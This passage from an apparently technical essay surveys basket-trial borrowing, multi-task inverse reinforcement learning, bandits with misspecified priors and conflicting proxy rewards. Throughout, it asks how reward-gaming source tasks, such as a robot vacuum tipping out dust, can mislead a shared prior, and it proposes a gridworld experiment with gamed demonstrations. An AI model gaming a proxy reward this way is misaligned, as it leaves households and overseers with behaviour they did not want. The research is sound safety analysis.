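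In Chu and Yuan's simulations, the posterior distribution of the between-group variance was almost the same when all four groups responded as when only two did. They attribute the false positives to the model's failure to distinguish these cases.

That can't be the whole explanation, because knowing the variance would not have removed the problem. With two groups at 45% and two at 20%, the true log-odds have a variance of about 0.35. A group of 30 patients with a true rate of 20% has a squared standard error of about 0.21. By the shrinkage formula, a model that used the correct variance would still pull this group more than a third of the way to the shared mean and estimate its rate at about 24%. The normal distribution assumes that most groups lie near the middle, but none do here because the drug either works in a tumour type or doesn't.

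### Borrowing only when the groups look alike

Chu and Yuan's remedy is to stop estimating the between-task variance and set it with a rule chosen before the trial. The rule starts with a standard measure of how much the groups' results differ. If $\bar{p}$ is the response rate among all patients together, the measure is

$$T = \sum_j \frac{(y_j - n_j\bar{p})^2}{n_j\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

Each term compares the number of responses in one group with the number expected if the drug worked equally well everywhere. For the five cohorts that took vemurafenib alone, $T$ is about 8, and the colorectal cohort accounts for half of it. If all five had the same true rate, $T$ would be about 4 on average. The rule then converts $T$ into a variance:

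$$\tau^2 = \exp(a + b\log T)$$

To choose $a$ and $b$, the designers simulate trials in which the drug works in every group and record the median $T$. They set $\tau^2$ to 1 at this median, which allows substantial borrowing. They then simulate trials in which the drug works in some groups and fails in the rest, and find the median $T$ for each possible split. They set $\tau^2$ to 80 at the smallest of these medians, which practically stops the borrowing. These two conditions determine $a$ and $b$.

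For the trial with four groups, this gave $a = -5.98$ and $b = 6.83$. The variance rises from 1 to 80 as $T$ goes from about 2.4 to 4.6, and doubling $T$ multiplies it by more than 100. With two groups at 45% and two at 20%, the average variance by the end of the trial was about 23,000. No plausible set of response rates varies that much, so $\tau^2$ no longer describes the groups and effectively just turns borrowing on or off.

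The switch works well when the groups clearly differ. In the simulations with response rates of 20% and 45%, it reduced the false positive rate to between 11% and 12%, close to the rate without borrowing. However, when the drug works in every group, the switch lowers power from 97% to 81%. It is also less effective when the differences are smaller. When three groups had a true response rate of 30% and the fourth had 20%, the false positive rate was 20%, because the designers had calibrated the switch for responding groups at 35%.

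One group that differs can also stop the borrowing among all the others. Chu and Yuan acknowledge that, for this reason, their method performs much like separate analyses in most of their mixed scenarios. The single gamed home in version (b) of the vacuum example had a similar effect. A trial's designers can relax the rule and let borrowing continue when only one group fails to respond, but this raises the risk of a false positive for that group.

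The calibration needs only the planned group sizes and the two reference response rates, so investigators can fix the rule in the trial's protocol. This prevents them from choosing how much to borrow after seeing which amount makes the drug look effective.

### Thresholds set for a trial in which nothing works

Every method in these simulations had a false-positive rate of 10% when no group responded. Designers commonly use this scenario to set the threshold for success, but doing so doesn't guarantee a 10% rate when some groups respond. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues examine the problem in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2025).

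The simulated trial had four existing groups of 24 patients and a new group of 14 that joined later. The response rate was 20% in groups where the drug was ineffective and 40% where it was effective. The model gave each group some prior probability of being unlike the rest, which should make it safer than the basic hierarchical model. The drug was declared effective in a group if the probability that the group's response rate exceeded 20% was above a threshold.

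A separate analysis of the new group needed a threshold of 0.90 to keep the false-positive rate at 10%. With borrowing, 0.84 was enough when no group responded, because the other four groups lowered the new group's estimate. When the other four did respond, they raised that estimate, and with the threshold still at 0.84, the new group's false-positive rate rose to nearly 30%.

Daniells and colleagues propose setting the threshold over several scenarios at once. They simulated trials in which anywhere from none to all four of the existing groups responded. They collected the probabilities that the model assigned to groups where the drug did not work, and chose a threshold that only 10% of those probabilities exceeded. For the new group, this raised the threshold from 0.84 to 0.90. When all four existing groups responded and the new one didn't, the false-positive rate fell to 13%. It stayed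 above 10% because the method controls the average rate over the scenarios, not the rate in each one.

A stricter threshold also misses more real effects. The target power was 80%, but in the worst case the new group's power fell to about 53%, compared with 61% under the usual calibration. The larger groups lost much less power.

An engineer can make the same mistake when testing a shared reward prior. If they test it only on tasks with sound rewards, they may find few errors and set a high limit on how much the system can borrow across tasks. Those results are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a deployment where some rewards are gamed.

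### From response rates to rewards

The new group in this trial is in much the same position as the target home, and the pull on its estimate is the same whether the data describe tumours or household preferences. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a handful of source tasks can mislead a small target task. The effect can also be large, since false positives rose from 10% to more than 50% in simulations with ordinary models and plausible response rates.

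The trials differ from homes where the reward is gamed in how they measure success. Doctors compare scans using fixed criteria, and tumours can't adapt to those criteria to appear smaller. The lung cancer results were a fair measure of how well vemurafenib worked in lung cancer, but applying them to colorectal cancer would have been a mistake. More patients would therefore have helped by moving each group's estimate closer to its own true rate. In a home where the reward is gamed, more data only makes the system more certain of the wrong reward.

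Calibrated borrowing also depends on accurate measurement, and it can fail as the estimated variance did when three gamed homes agreed. Suppose three groups of 30 patients each report 14 responses, and a fourth group has one response among five patients. $T$ is then about 1.4, below the average of 3 expected if all four groups had the same true rate. If a shared measurement error produced the 14 responses in each large group, only the fourth group would have sound data, but the low $T$ would favour pulling its estimate towards those of the other three.

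## A gridworld where rewards are inferred from demonstrations of several tasks

A basket trial estimates one number for each group of patients, whereas a reward inferred from behaviour has many weights, and a demonstration may determine some of them while giving no information about others. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied partial pooling to such rewards in a gridworld where they knew the true reward of every task. The demonstrator in every source task pursued the true reward. Like the cancer trials, the experiment therefore shows how sharing performs when tasks differ, but not when a source is gamed.

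### A penalty for straying from the average

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator usually, but not always, chooses good actions. The probability of an action rises exponentially with the reward the demonstrator can expect after taking it. The learner guesses the reward weights, predicts how someone with those weights would behave, and compares the prediction with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator visits gold more often than predicted, the learner raises the weight on gold. It repeats this until the predicted and observed visits match.

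To share information between tasks, Gleave and Habryka penalise the distance between a task's weights $\theta_i$ and the average $\bar\theta$ over all tasks. With $\xi_{ij}$ for the $j$-th demonstration of task $i$, the learner maximises

$$\sum_j \log P(\xi_{ij} \mid \theta_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

This has the same effect as a normal prior centred on the average with a between-task variance of $1/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger shrinkage. It is similar to Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchical model but simpler, because it gives one best estimate instead of a range of plausible ones.

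The learner keeps recomputing the average from its current estimates. Each task counts equally, but a task with one demonstration hardly moves the average compared with a task with 1,000, because its estimate comes mostly from the average itself. In the normal model of the four homes, this procedure gives exactly the weighted mean used there.

The paper's objective sums over the demonstrations, but the gradient it derives from that objective averages them. If the learner follows the gradient as printed, the penalty does not weaken relative to the data as demonstrations accumulate. More demonstrations would then make the target task's reward estimate less noisy without reducing the other tasks' influence on it.

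A year earlier, Li and Burdick used a similar penalty in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing*. They assumed that one demonstrator has a baseline reward for every place and changes it as little as possible for each task. They tested several penalties for departing from the baseline in ten simulated hilly landscapes with 12 destinations each. Sharing brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones, and the Huber penalty did best on average. This penalty grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so it pulls less strongly than a squared penalty on a task that is far from the rest.

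### Two demonstrations instead of fifty

Gleave and Habryka use a nine-by-nine grid. Some cells are walls, and the rest contain dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. An agent moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Reward A gives 1 for silver and 0 for gold, reward B gives the reverse, and reward A+B gives 1 for either. All three assign the same values to the other terrain, including a penalty of 10 for lava. The learner is not given the material in each cell, so it has to infer a separate reward for every cell.

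Each reward served as the target in turn. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each of the other two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the target. Gleave and Habryka compared the penalty method with learning from the target's demonstrations alone and with full pooling, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

With the penalty, the learner found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two target demonstrations, and in the best run after one. Without sharing, even the best run needed at least 50 demonstrations, and several runs still had a negative total reward after 100. Full pooling worked well for A+B, because an agent that seeks only gold or only silver does nearly as well under the A+B reward. Full pooling never earned a positive reward on A or B. Even with 100 target demonstrations, the other tasks supplied more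 than 95% of the pooled data.

No method worked on A or B without target demonstrations, and the average of the source rewards suggests why. When A is the target, both sources reward gold but only one rewards silver. If the learner recovered those rewards exactly, their average would be 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver, so the agent would go to the gold, which is worth nothing under A. A target demonstration that goes to the silver is evidence against this preference for gold. The learner can still use the source demonstrations to learn what the tasks share, such as where the lava is.

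Sharing therefore succeeded under favourable conditions. The tasks differed only in their rewards for gold and silver, and the target's few demonstrations showed which the demonstrator preferred. In the robot vacuum example, by contrast, the second home's demonstrations fitted the gamed reward about as well as the true one.

The graphs comparing the methods show the best of each method's five runs. This makes the failures of the two alternatives more convincing, since even their best runs did badly. The best run alone would exaggerate the success of sharing, but Gleave and Habryka also report that all five runs with sharing succeeded after two demonstrations.

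### How strong the penalty should be

Gleave and Habryka tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, this time reporting averages over the five seeds. With few target demonstrations, the weakest penalty gave erratic results, as expected when a learner uses little information from other tasks. The strongest penalty also gave erratic results. A penalty of 0.1 had the highest average and the least variation, and they used it for the main comparison.

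They conjecture that the strongest penalty made the learner too sensitive to the particular demonstrations it saw from the other tasks. This is plausible, but each source had 1,000 demonstrations, so chance differences between sets of source data should have been small. Strong shrinkage may instead have left gold and silver with nearly equal estimated rewards in the target task, so a slightly different target demonstration could send the agent to the wrong one. Redrawing the source demonstrations while keeping the target's fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

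All three settings of $\lambda$ came close to optimal after 20 target demonstrations, so the choice matters mainly when the target has very little data, which is also when it is hardest to make. Gleave and Habryka could compare settings because they knew the target's true reward. An engineer with two demonstrations of a new task would have to choose $\lambda$ some other way, perhaps using tasks with more data, which may include a gamed task.

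### Learning a starting point instead

A penalty on weights is harder to justify for neural networks, because a small change to some parameters may alter the rewards a great deal, while a large change to others does almost nothing. Gleave and Habryka instead tried to meta-learn a starting point for the parameters. They tested this on a simulated car between two hills, each with a flag on top, where one flag earned 100 points and the other lost 100, but the results showed little about sharing. When the correct flag was always on the same side, the learner needed no help from other tasks. When its side varied, the underlying method was unreliable even after 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learned version failed too.

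Xu and colleagues had more success with a learned starting point. They split the demonstrations of each training task into two sets. From a common starting point $\theta$, the learner takes a training step on the first set:

$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{first}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and $\alpha$ is the step size. The learner then checks how well the adjusted reward, with parameters $\phi_i$, explains the second set, and moves $\theta$ in the direction that would have improved this fit. Repeating this over many tasks produces a starting point that adapts well, even if it is a poor reward for any single task. The networks trained with one step per task, but results on a new task kept improving with up to 20 steps.

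The first test used a map seen from above, with three objects drawn from a set of 100. The agent had to reach one object, avoid the other two and prefer some kinds of terrain. Xu and colleagues gave the learner demonstrations on one map and tested the reward it inferred on another with the objects rearranged, so memorising a route would not help. The learned starting point did much better than training from scratch when demonstrations were few, but with 20 or more the two were about equal. The learned starting point also did best with objects that had not appeared in training.

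The second test used the simulated houses. The table shows success rates after five demonstrations, separately for tasks where the agent only had to reach something and tasks where it also had to carry an object.

| Method | Familiar houses, reach | Familiar houses, carry | New houses, reach | New houses, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
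| Learned starting point | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Learned starting point, before any demonstrations | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the carrying tasks. These rates imply an overall success rate of about 72% in familiar houses, not the paper's 77.3%, so the advantage over training from scratch is probably nearer six percentage points than twelve. The last row resembles the gridworld result, because the prior helped little until the learner saw some demonstrations of the target.

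The new objects and houses looked unfamiliar, but the tasks were still of the same kinds as in training. These tests therefore did not seriously challenge the method's assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

The second set of demonstrations would not reveal a gamed source either. If the agent in a training task has learned the robot vacuum's bag trick, both sets will contain the trick. A starting point that leads quickly to a reward for collecting dust will then explain the second set well, so training will favour that starting point.

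### Few-demonstration learning since 2018

The methods in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) train a network on demonstrations of many tasks. Given an action and a demonstration of a task, the network predicts whether an expert at that task would take the action. A second network, trained for the target task, estimates how many steps the agent is from a situation an expert would be in, and the agent receives extra reward for getting closer.

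Across nine simulated tasks, including mazes, stacking blocks and opening doors, this method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.0% for PEMIRL, a meta-learned reward method from 2019. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's low success rate to how much of a fixed budget meta-training uses when there is only one target task, so the gap does not mean that meta-learned priors always perform this badly. They did not test Xu and colleagues' method. Using four source tasks instead of two improved block stacking, but using eight made little further difference.

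One of the weaker methods in the comparison learned a reward from demonstrations in advance and held it fixed while an agent trained on it. It succeeded 14.6% of the time, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the agent exploiting flaws in the reward. Their own method keeps retraining the shared network, using the agent's latest behaviour as examples of what an expert would not do, which should make such flaws harder to exploit.

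That defence addresses gaming in the target but not an error inherited from a source. The method also relabels some of the agent's states as expert states for the target when the shared network's confidence is high enough. If the network had learned a gamed behaviour from the source demonstrations, this step could make the error look like evidence from the target.

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) describes a method that shares even more. It learns a single reward from several source tasks and uses it in a target task with no demonstrations. In one example, the sources are simulated four-legged robots with different pairs of legs disabled, and the target has another pair disabled. A reward based on torso movement can carry over because the goal is the same in each case. In the gridworld, the goals differed, and the sources alone were not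 enough for A or B. Such a method would also have no target demonstrations with which to correct a gamed source.

Tran and colleagues keep a separate reward for each agent and use little computation to share information between agents. The slowest part of their calculation grows with the number of common patterns instead of the number of agents, and with 128 tasks their method ran up to 13 times faster than one that handles each task separately. They assume that every agent behaves nearly optimally for its own reward. An agent that games a proxy can satisfy this assumption, and the method would then recover the proxy accurately and treat it as what the agent's designer wanted.

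### The missing experiment

A limited search found no published experiment that deliberately includes a gamed reward among the sources of a multitask reward learner. The gridworld results partly address this case, because the learner observes only behaviour. It would receive the same demonstrations, and make the same estimate for target A, whether the designer of task B wanted gold, or wanted silver but wrote the wrong reward. The results for A therefore also show that two accurate demonstrations can override a misspecified source when they bear directly on the error. They don't show what happens when the target's demonstrations provide almost no evidence about the error.

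A small change to the grid would test this. Suppose the gold sensor in the source tasks registers the glow of one lava patch as gold. The proxy rewards would then give 1 for standing on the patch, where the true rewards would give -10, so an agent could score highly on the proxy without ever reaching gold. The experimenter would generate 1,000 demonstrations for each source task from agents that maximise the proxy, starting some of them near the patch so that they use it.

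The target task would keep reward A and its honest demonstrations, which would all start closer to the silver than to the patch. An agent that valued both equally would still go to the silver, so these demonstrations would provide little information about the patch. After training, the experimenter would place the agent beside the patch and score its behaviour with the true reward.

Without evidence from the target, the penalty pulls the target's weight on the patch to the average of the source weights. If the learner recovers those weights exactly, the average is −10 with two honest sources and −4.5 with one gamed source, so the agent should stay off the lava in both cases. With two gamed sources, the average is 1, and the agent may walk onto the patch and stay there, losing 10 points at every step. A single gamed source could cause the same failure if its proxy gave the patch a weight above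 10. Inverse reinforcement learning rarely recovers weights exactly, so the experiment would need to measure how far the results differ from these predictions.

The main comparison would be between the same learner with and without the source data, using 1 to 100 target demonstrations and each setting of $\lambda$. The results should be averages over many seeds, not the best of five. A second version would start some target demonstrations beside the patch, so that they show the demonstrator walking away from it. If the harm disappears in that version but persists in the first, then it depends on whether the target's data cover the error, and just collecting more demonstrations would not be enough.

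The experimenter could also tell the learner which cells contain lava and have it infer one weight for all of them. An error from a single patch could then spread to all the lava in the target's grid. But any target demonstration that detoured around lava would count as evidence against the error, even if it went nowhere near the patch. Gleave and Habryka have published their code, so these changes should require little new work.

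## Bandit problems with a prior learned from earlier tasks

Gleave and Habryka could measure the effect of sharing only in the environments they built. For a simpler kind of problem, the *bandit*, researchers have proved how much reward a learner can lose by using a wrong prior. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and sees the payoff of each option it chooses. Seeing payoffs gives it an advantage over a system that infers rewards from demonstrations, which may never see one.

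A learner's *regret* is the reward it misses by not choosing the best option every time. *Thompson sampling* is a popular way to keep regret low. At each step, the learner randomly draws one possible set of average payoffs from its current beliefs and picks the option that would be best if that draw were correct. It then updates its beliefs with the payoff it receives. Its chance of picking an option equals the probability it assigns to that option being best, so its early choices depend heavily on its prior.

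### The cost of a slightly wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two learners that both use Thompson sampling. The tasks come from a true prior $P$. One learner starts from $P$, and the other starts from a different prior $P'$. Over $H$ steps, the difference in their expected total reward is at most

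$$2H^2 \cdot \varepsilon \cdot B$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of the best and worst options. The distance $\varepsilon$ between the priors is their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If one prior assigns a 90% probability to a household preferring quiet cleaning and the other assigns 80%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

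One factor of $H$ in $H^2$ comes from the chance that the two learners ever choose differently, and the other comes from the loss that can follow. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the learner's beliefs, so two learners with the same history choose differently with a probability no greater than the distance between their current beliefs. Averaged over possible histories, that distance is at most $2\varepsilon$ at every step. The chance that they choose differently at any point in $H$ steps is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$. Once they have done so, the second learner can lose up to $B$ at each step, or $HB$ in total.

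The bound holds for priors of any shape and for any number of options. But no learner can lose more than $HB$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2H)$. With ten steps, this means the priors must be less than 0.05 apart.

A gamed source can easily push the learned and true priors further apart than that. Suppose the true weights in the vacuum example follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The gamed home in version (a) moved the shared mean to 2.53, which puts the learned prior at a distance of 0.87 from the true one. Even a shift of about 0.06 in the mean would make the bound useless over ten steps.

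### When the loss grows with the square of the horizon

In many problems the loss is far below the bound. Suppose a robot vacuum has two modes, quiet and thorough. The mode a household likes gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0. 90% of households like the quiet mode, but the learned prior puts the share at 80%. On the first night, a robot with the true prior picks the right mode 82% of the time, and one with the learned prior picks it 74% of the time. The first reward then shows which mode the household likes. The wrong prior therefore lowers the total expected reward by 0.08, no matter how many nights follow, while the bound for ten nights is 20.

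Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the loss grows with $H^2$ for some pairs of priors. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss can be about $H^2\varepsilon/2$ when there are many more options than steps and $\varepsilon$ is small.

A second vacuum example has this property. The robot now has 10,000 ordinary settings and one diagnostic setting. Exactly one of these 10,001 settings suits the household and gives a reward of 1. The others give almost no reward, but when the diagnostic setting is one of them, its tiny reward identifies the suitable setting. Under the true prior, the diagnostic setting is the suitable one for 1% of households. The learned prior gives this a probability of zero and spreads the missing 1% over the ordinary settings, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

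With the true prior, Thompson sampling tries the diagnostic setting on about 1% of nights, and after the first try it picks the right setting every night. With the learned prior, it never tries the diagnostic setting and has almost no chance of finding the right one by luck. The loss is about 0.44 over ten nights and 1.8 over twenty, so it roughly quadruples when the horizon doubles. The household's payoffs are available throughout, but the wrong prior keeps the robot from choosing the setting that would expose the error.

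An algorithm that bases each choice on $n$ draws instead of one can be up to $n$ times as sensitive to the prior. This matters for algorithms that look ahead, because they may need thousands of draws to work out which options would be informative.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

The same bound suggests a meta-learning method in which a system explores some early tasks, estimates the prior from them, and uses that estimate in later tasks. For yes-or-no payoffs, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of early tasks sufficient to estimate the prior to within $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by four. Doubling the horizon while keeping the guaranteed loss fixed multiplies it by sixteen.

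In one simulated experiment, each task had six options and ten steps, and the options formed two groups of three with strongly correlated payoffs. A learner that estimated both the average payoffs and the correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks performed almost as well as one given the true prior, while a learner that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

Another experiment had 20 options and 16 possible tasks, four of which made up 90% of the cases. The misspecified learner started with a uniform prior over all 16 tasks. Thompson sampling found the best option on its first try about 20% of the time with the true prior and 6% with the uniform prior. The distance between these priors is 0.65, far too large for the bound to be informative.

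Four of the options in that experiment gave little reward but quickly identified the task. Thompson sampling never chose them, even with the true prior, because they were never the best option. An algorithm that looked one step ahead tried them first, even when it started from the wrong prior. So an algorithm with a weaker worst-case guarantee can still be better at finding evidence that identifies the task.

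The wrong priors in these experiments were vague, not confidently wrong, so the results show what a learner gains from a good prior but not what it loses from a prior learned from gamed tasks. The meta-learning guarantee also assumes that earlier and later tasks come from the same distribution. If some of the earlier tasks are gamed, collecting more tasks brings the estimate closer to a mixture of sound and gamed rewards.

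The bound is still useful when gamed tasks are rare. If a fraction $f$ of the source tasks are gamed and the system learns the mixture exactly, the learned prior is at most $f$ from the true one. With five steps and $f$ at 1%, the loss is at most a tenth of the largest possible loss. With $f$ at 10%, the bound allows the largest possible loss. The bound does not protect a system that fits a single normal distribution to the mixture, because a few extreme values can shift the mean for every task.

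### Priors that rule out the truth

A Bayesian learner usually recovers from a bad prior over a very long horizon, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability. In *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021) analyze the case where the prior gives the truth zero probability.

In one example, a learner predicts a series of outcomes that are each 0 or 1. In the source task, 80% of outcomes are 1, and the learner has enough data to know this. In the target task, 60% are 1, but the learner is certain that the two rates differ by at most ten percentage points, so it considers only rates between 70% and 90%. As target data accumulate, its estimate settles at 70%.

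This is a prediction problem and not a bandit, so the learner sees every outcome whatever it does. Its loss on each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and its regret is its total loss minus that of a predictor who knows the true rate. Wu and colleagues prove that after enough predictions $n$, the regret is at least

$$n \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{0.6} \,\Vert\, P_{0.7}\right) \approx 0.023\,n$$

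The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average extra loss per prediction from using a rate of 70% when the true rate is 60%. Without the source data, the regret would grow only logarithmically in $n$. The table applies their formulas and assumes that each learner starts with a uniform prior over the rates its model allows.

| Number of predictions | No source data | Rates may differ by up to 30 points | Rates may differ by up to 10 points |
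|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | at least 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.1 | at least 23 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.2 | at least 226 |

The possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. When the assumption is sound, source data give a total benefit of about 0.7, which does not grow with more predictions. The harm from a wrong assumption increases with every prediction.

A normal prior never rules out any value, so the regret it adds eventually stops growing, though the total can still be large. In another of their simulations, the target had two unknown parameters, and the prior for each was centered on its source value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true values differed from the source values by 0.5 and 0.35, or 5 and 3.5 standard deviations. By their formula, the source data add about 16 to the long-run regret.

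A system can also rule out the true weight even if nobody chose to exclude it. In version (c) of the vacuum example, where the estimated between-task variance was zero, the target's demonstrations could still move the shared mean a little because the system was estimating everything together. If it had fixed the prior before reaching the target home, the prior would have put all its probability on the wrong weight, and no number of demonstrations would have changed the estimate.

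### Wrong beliefs about the sources

*Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) analyses a learner that is wrong about the sources, whereas Wu and colleagues' learner was wrong about how the target relates to the source. Being wrong about the sources is closer to the case of a gamed reward.

In one model, the data in each task depend on a shared parameter $\theta$ and a local parameter $\psi$ that does not carry over to other tasks. In a medical study, $\theta$ might be the effect of a treatment and $\psi$ the quality of care in a particular clinic. Suppose the treatment adds 1 to a patient's score and good care adds 2, but every treated patient in the source data also received good care, so the data show only the combined effect of 3. A learner that assumes care has no effect will estimate the treatment effect as 3 and predict the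 same effect in the next clinic.

Data from a home where the reward was gamed can mislead a system in the same way. Here the shared parameter is the household's preference for clean floors, and the local parameter is the bag trick.

Sloman and colleagues measure what the learner gains from the sources by the average change in the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true $\theta$. They call the transfer negative if this gain is zero or less, a definition based on beliefs and not on errors in the target task. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that

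$$\text{gain} \le a\,(b - \Delta)$$

where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $\Delta$. The quantity $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the source data and the distribution the learner would expect if it knew $\theta$ but kept its beliefs about the local parameters. If those beliefs are wrong enough, $\Delta$ exceeds $b$ and the transfer is negative. The inequality only limits the gain from above, so a small $\Delta$ does not guarantee that transfer will help.

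Their remedy, called PROMPT, does without a prior on the sources' local parameters. It first estimates the target's local parameter from indirect information, such as an expert's opinion of the clinic. (They call this "proxy information", but it has nothing to do with proxy rewards.) It then asks how probable each source observation would have been under the target's local conditions, and gives more weight to the observations that fit. The weight $R_i$ is an exponent on the likelihood:

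$$p(d_i \mid \theta,\ \psi_i = \psi_{\text{target}})^{R_i}$$

An observation with a weight near zero barely affects the estimate of $\theta$. Finally, PROMPT combines the two estimates to predict outcomes in the target, without needing to observe any there.

In simulations, PROMPT did about as well as ordinary Bayesian learning when the data could separate the shared effect from the local one, and generally better when they could not. Errors in the expert's opinion did not remove this advantage. Sloman and colleagues also tested PROMPT on data from 24 studies of treatments to help people stop smoking, using each study in turn as the target. PROMPT predicted the results better in most cases, although Sloman and colleagues had not expected much negative transfer in these data.

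PROMPT could help with the robot vacuum if an engineer knew that the target robot has a sealed bag and included bag-emptying in the model. The gamed logs would then be very improbable under the target's conditions, so PROMPT would give them little weight. Without a term for bag-emptying, PROMPT could not represent the difference.

The weights also depend on the learner's current beliefs about $\theta$. PROMPT can refine these beliefs over several rounds using the source data. If most of the sources are gamed in the same way, the beliefs may move towards the gamed value, which would make the gamed data appear more relevant. Sloman and colleagues do not establish when the refinement converges.

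### Guarantees for tasks with many steps

In a bandit, a choice does not affect which situation comes next, but in most reinforcement learning tasks it does. Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, extend Thompson sampling with a learned prior to such tasks. They assume that the value of acting optimally in each task depends on a list of parameters, and that every task's parameters come from the same normal distribution.

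Their simpler algorithm assumes that the covariance of this distribution is known. It handles the first tasks without a learned prior, then takes the plain average of the earlier tasks' estimates as the prior mean for the next task. Zhou and colleagues compare it with an ideal learner that knows the true prior. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra regret over $K$ tasks is at most

$$H^4 S^{3/2}\sqrt{A N K}$$

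where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of attempts at each task, each lasting $H$ steps. The guarantee improves on the one without a learned prior once $K$ exceeds roughly $H^2$. If the algorithm must also estimate the covariance, the requirement rises to about $N^2H^2$. For attempts of ten steps and 100 attempts per task, ignoring constants, that is a million tasks instead of a hundred.

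A gamed source breaks the assumption that each task's estimate scatters around a parameter drawn from the common distribution. The plain average weights every task equally, however long its log, which limits the influence of any single task. One gamed task among 100, with an error of 5, moves the prior mean by 0.05. But if a tenth of all tasks contain that error, the mean moves by 0.5, and adding more tasks in the same proportion does not reduce the shift.

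The version that estimates the covariance also widens the prior to account for the limited number of tasks seen. This protects against sampling error but not against an error that many tasks share. In simulations of a recommendation system, both versions performed almost as well as the ideal learner even when the prior was somewhat misspecified, but such misspecification is a milder problem than a gamed reward.

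### Whether feedback in the target can correct the prior

All these bandit guarantees assume that the learner sees the true rewards. A learner that doesn't see them can do worse than if it did nothing. For example, the robot in version (c) cleans each room three times and earns −2, whereas one pass would earn 10, two would earn 5 and none would earn 0.

Suppose the household reported the true reward every night. For one room, a bandit learner that tried each of the four choices once would lose 27 in total and then clean once every night. The robot that relies on its inferred reward loses 12 every night, so by the third night it has lost more than the bandit learner ever will. Running for longer gives it no evidence that the weight is wrong, because it computes its nightly score from that same weight.

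Real systems rarely run without any feedback. Households complain about noise, switch the robot off or change its settings, and each of these is evidence about the true reward. This feedback could correct a large error if the system treats it as evidence and the prior has not ruled out the true reward. But households complain only about problems they notice, and they may notice the noise of a third pass but not the dust that the robot has tipped under the sofa. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) proposes using expert feedback to adapt to a changed task, which would help here only if the experts inspected the floor and did not rely on the dust total.

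A bandit's payoffs may not be the true reward. Simchowitz and colleagues motivate their work with a news website that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new reader leaves. If the site counts clicks as payoffs, a learner with a wrong prior will gradually discover what each reader clicks on. But if the site's designers want well-informed readers, clicks are a proxy reward, and the learner can reach zero regret on clicks while still recommending the wrong articles.

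## Two conflicting rewards in a simulated kitchen

The wrong priors in the bandit experiments were vague, whereas a gamed source gives strong but misleading evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a closer case, in which a robot receives two proxy rewards and at least one may be misspecified. This setting is simpler than a shared prior because both proxies concern one true reward and there is no separate target task.

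In one example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words may confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may confidently infer that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the systems has a poor model of Alice.

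### Why multiplying the evidence fails

Bayes' rule combines two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. Suppose Alice's words indicate that she values cake 3 less than toast, and her choices indicate that she values it 3 more, each with a standard error of 0.5. With normal likelihoods and a flat prior, the combined estimate is zero, with a standard error of 0.35. The robot would conclude that Alice hardly cares which she gets, although zero is six standard errors from each source's estimate. It would also be more certain than if it had used either source alone, and just as certain as if the two had agreed perfectly.

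Such a conflict would almost never happen if both models of Alice were right. When one is wrong, every candidate reward makes at least one of the observations very improbable. Bayes' rule then rescales these tiny probabilities so that they add up to one, which hides the problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that better models of people would help, but doubt that anyone will build a perfect one. They want the robot to use a broader distribution that gives weight to both sources.

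A broad distribution is useful to a robot that can learn more before it commits. Suppose an assistant must book a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest one but usually buys cheap tickets. The options range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9, with two compromises in between. The assistant should treat all four as possible and ask her.

### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

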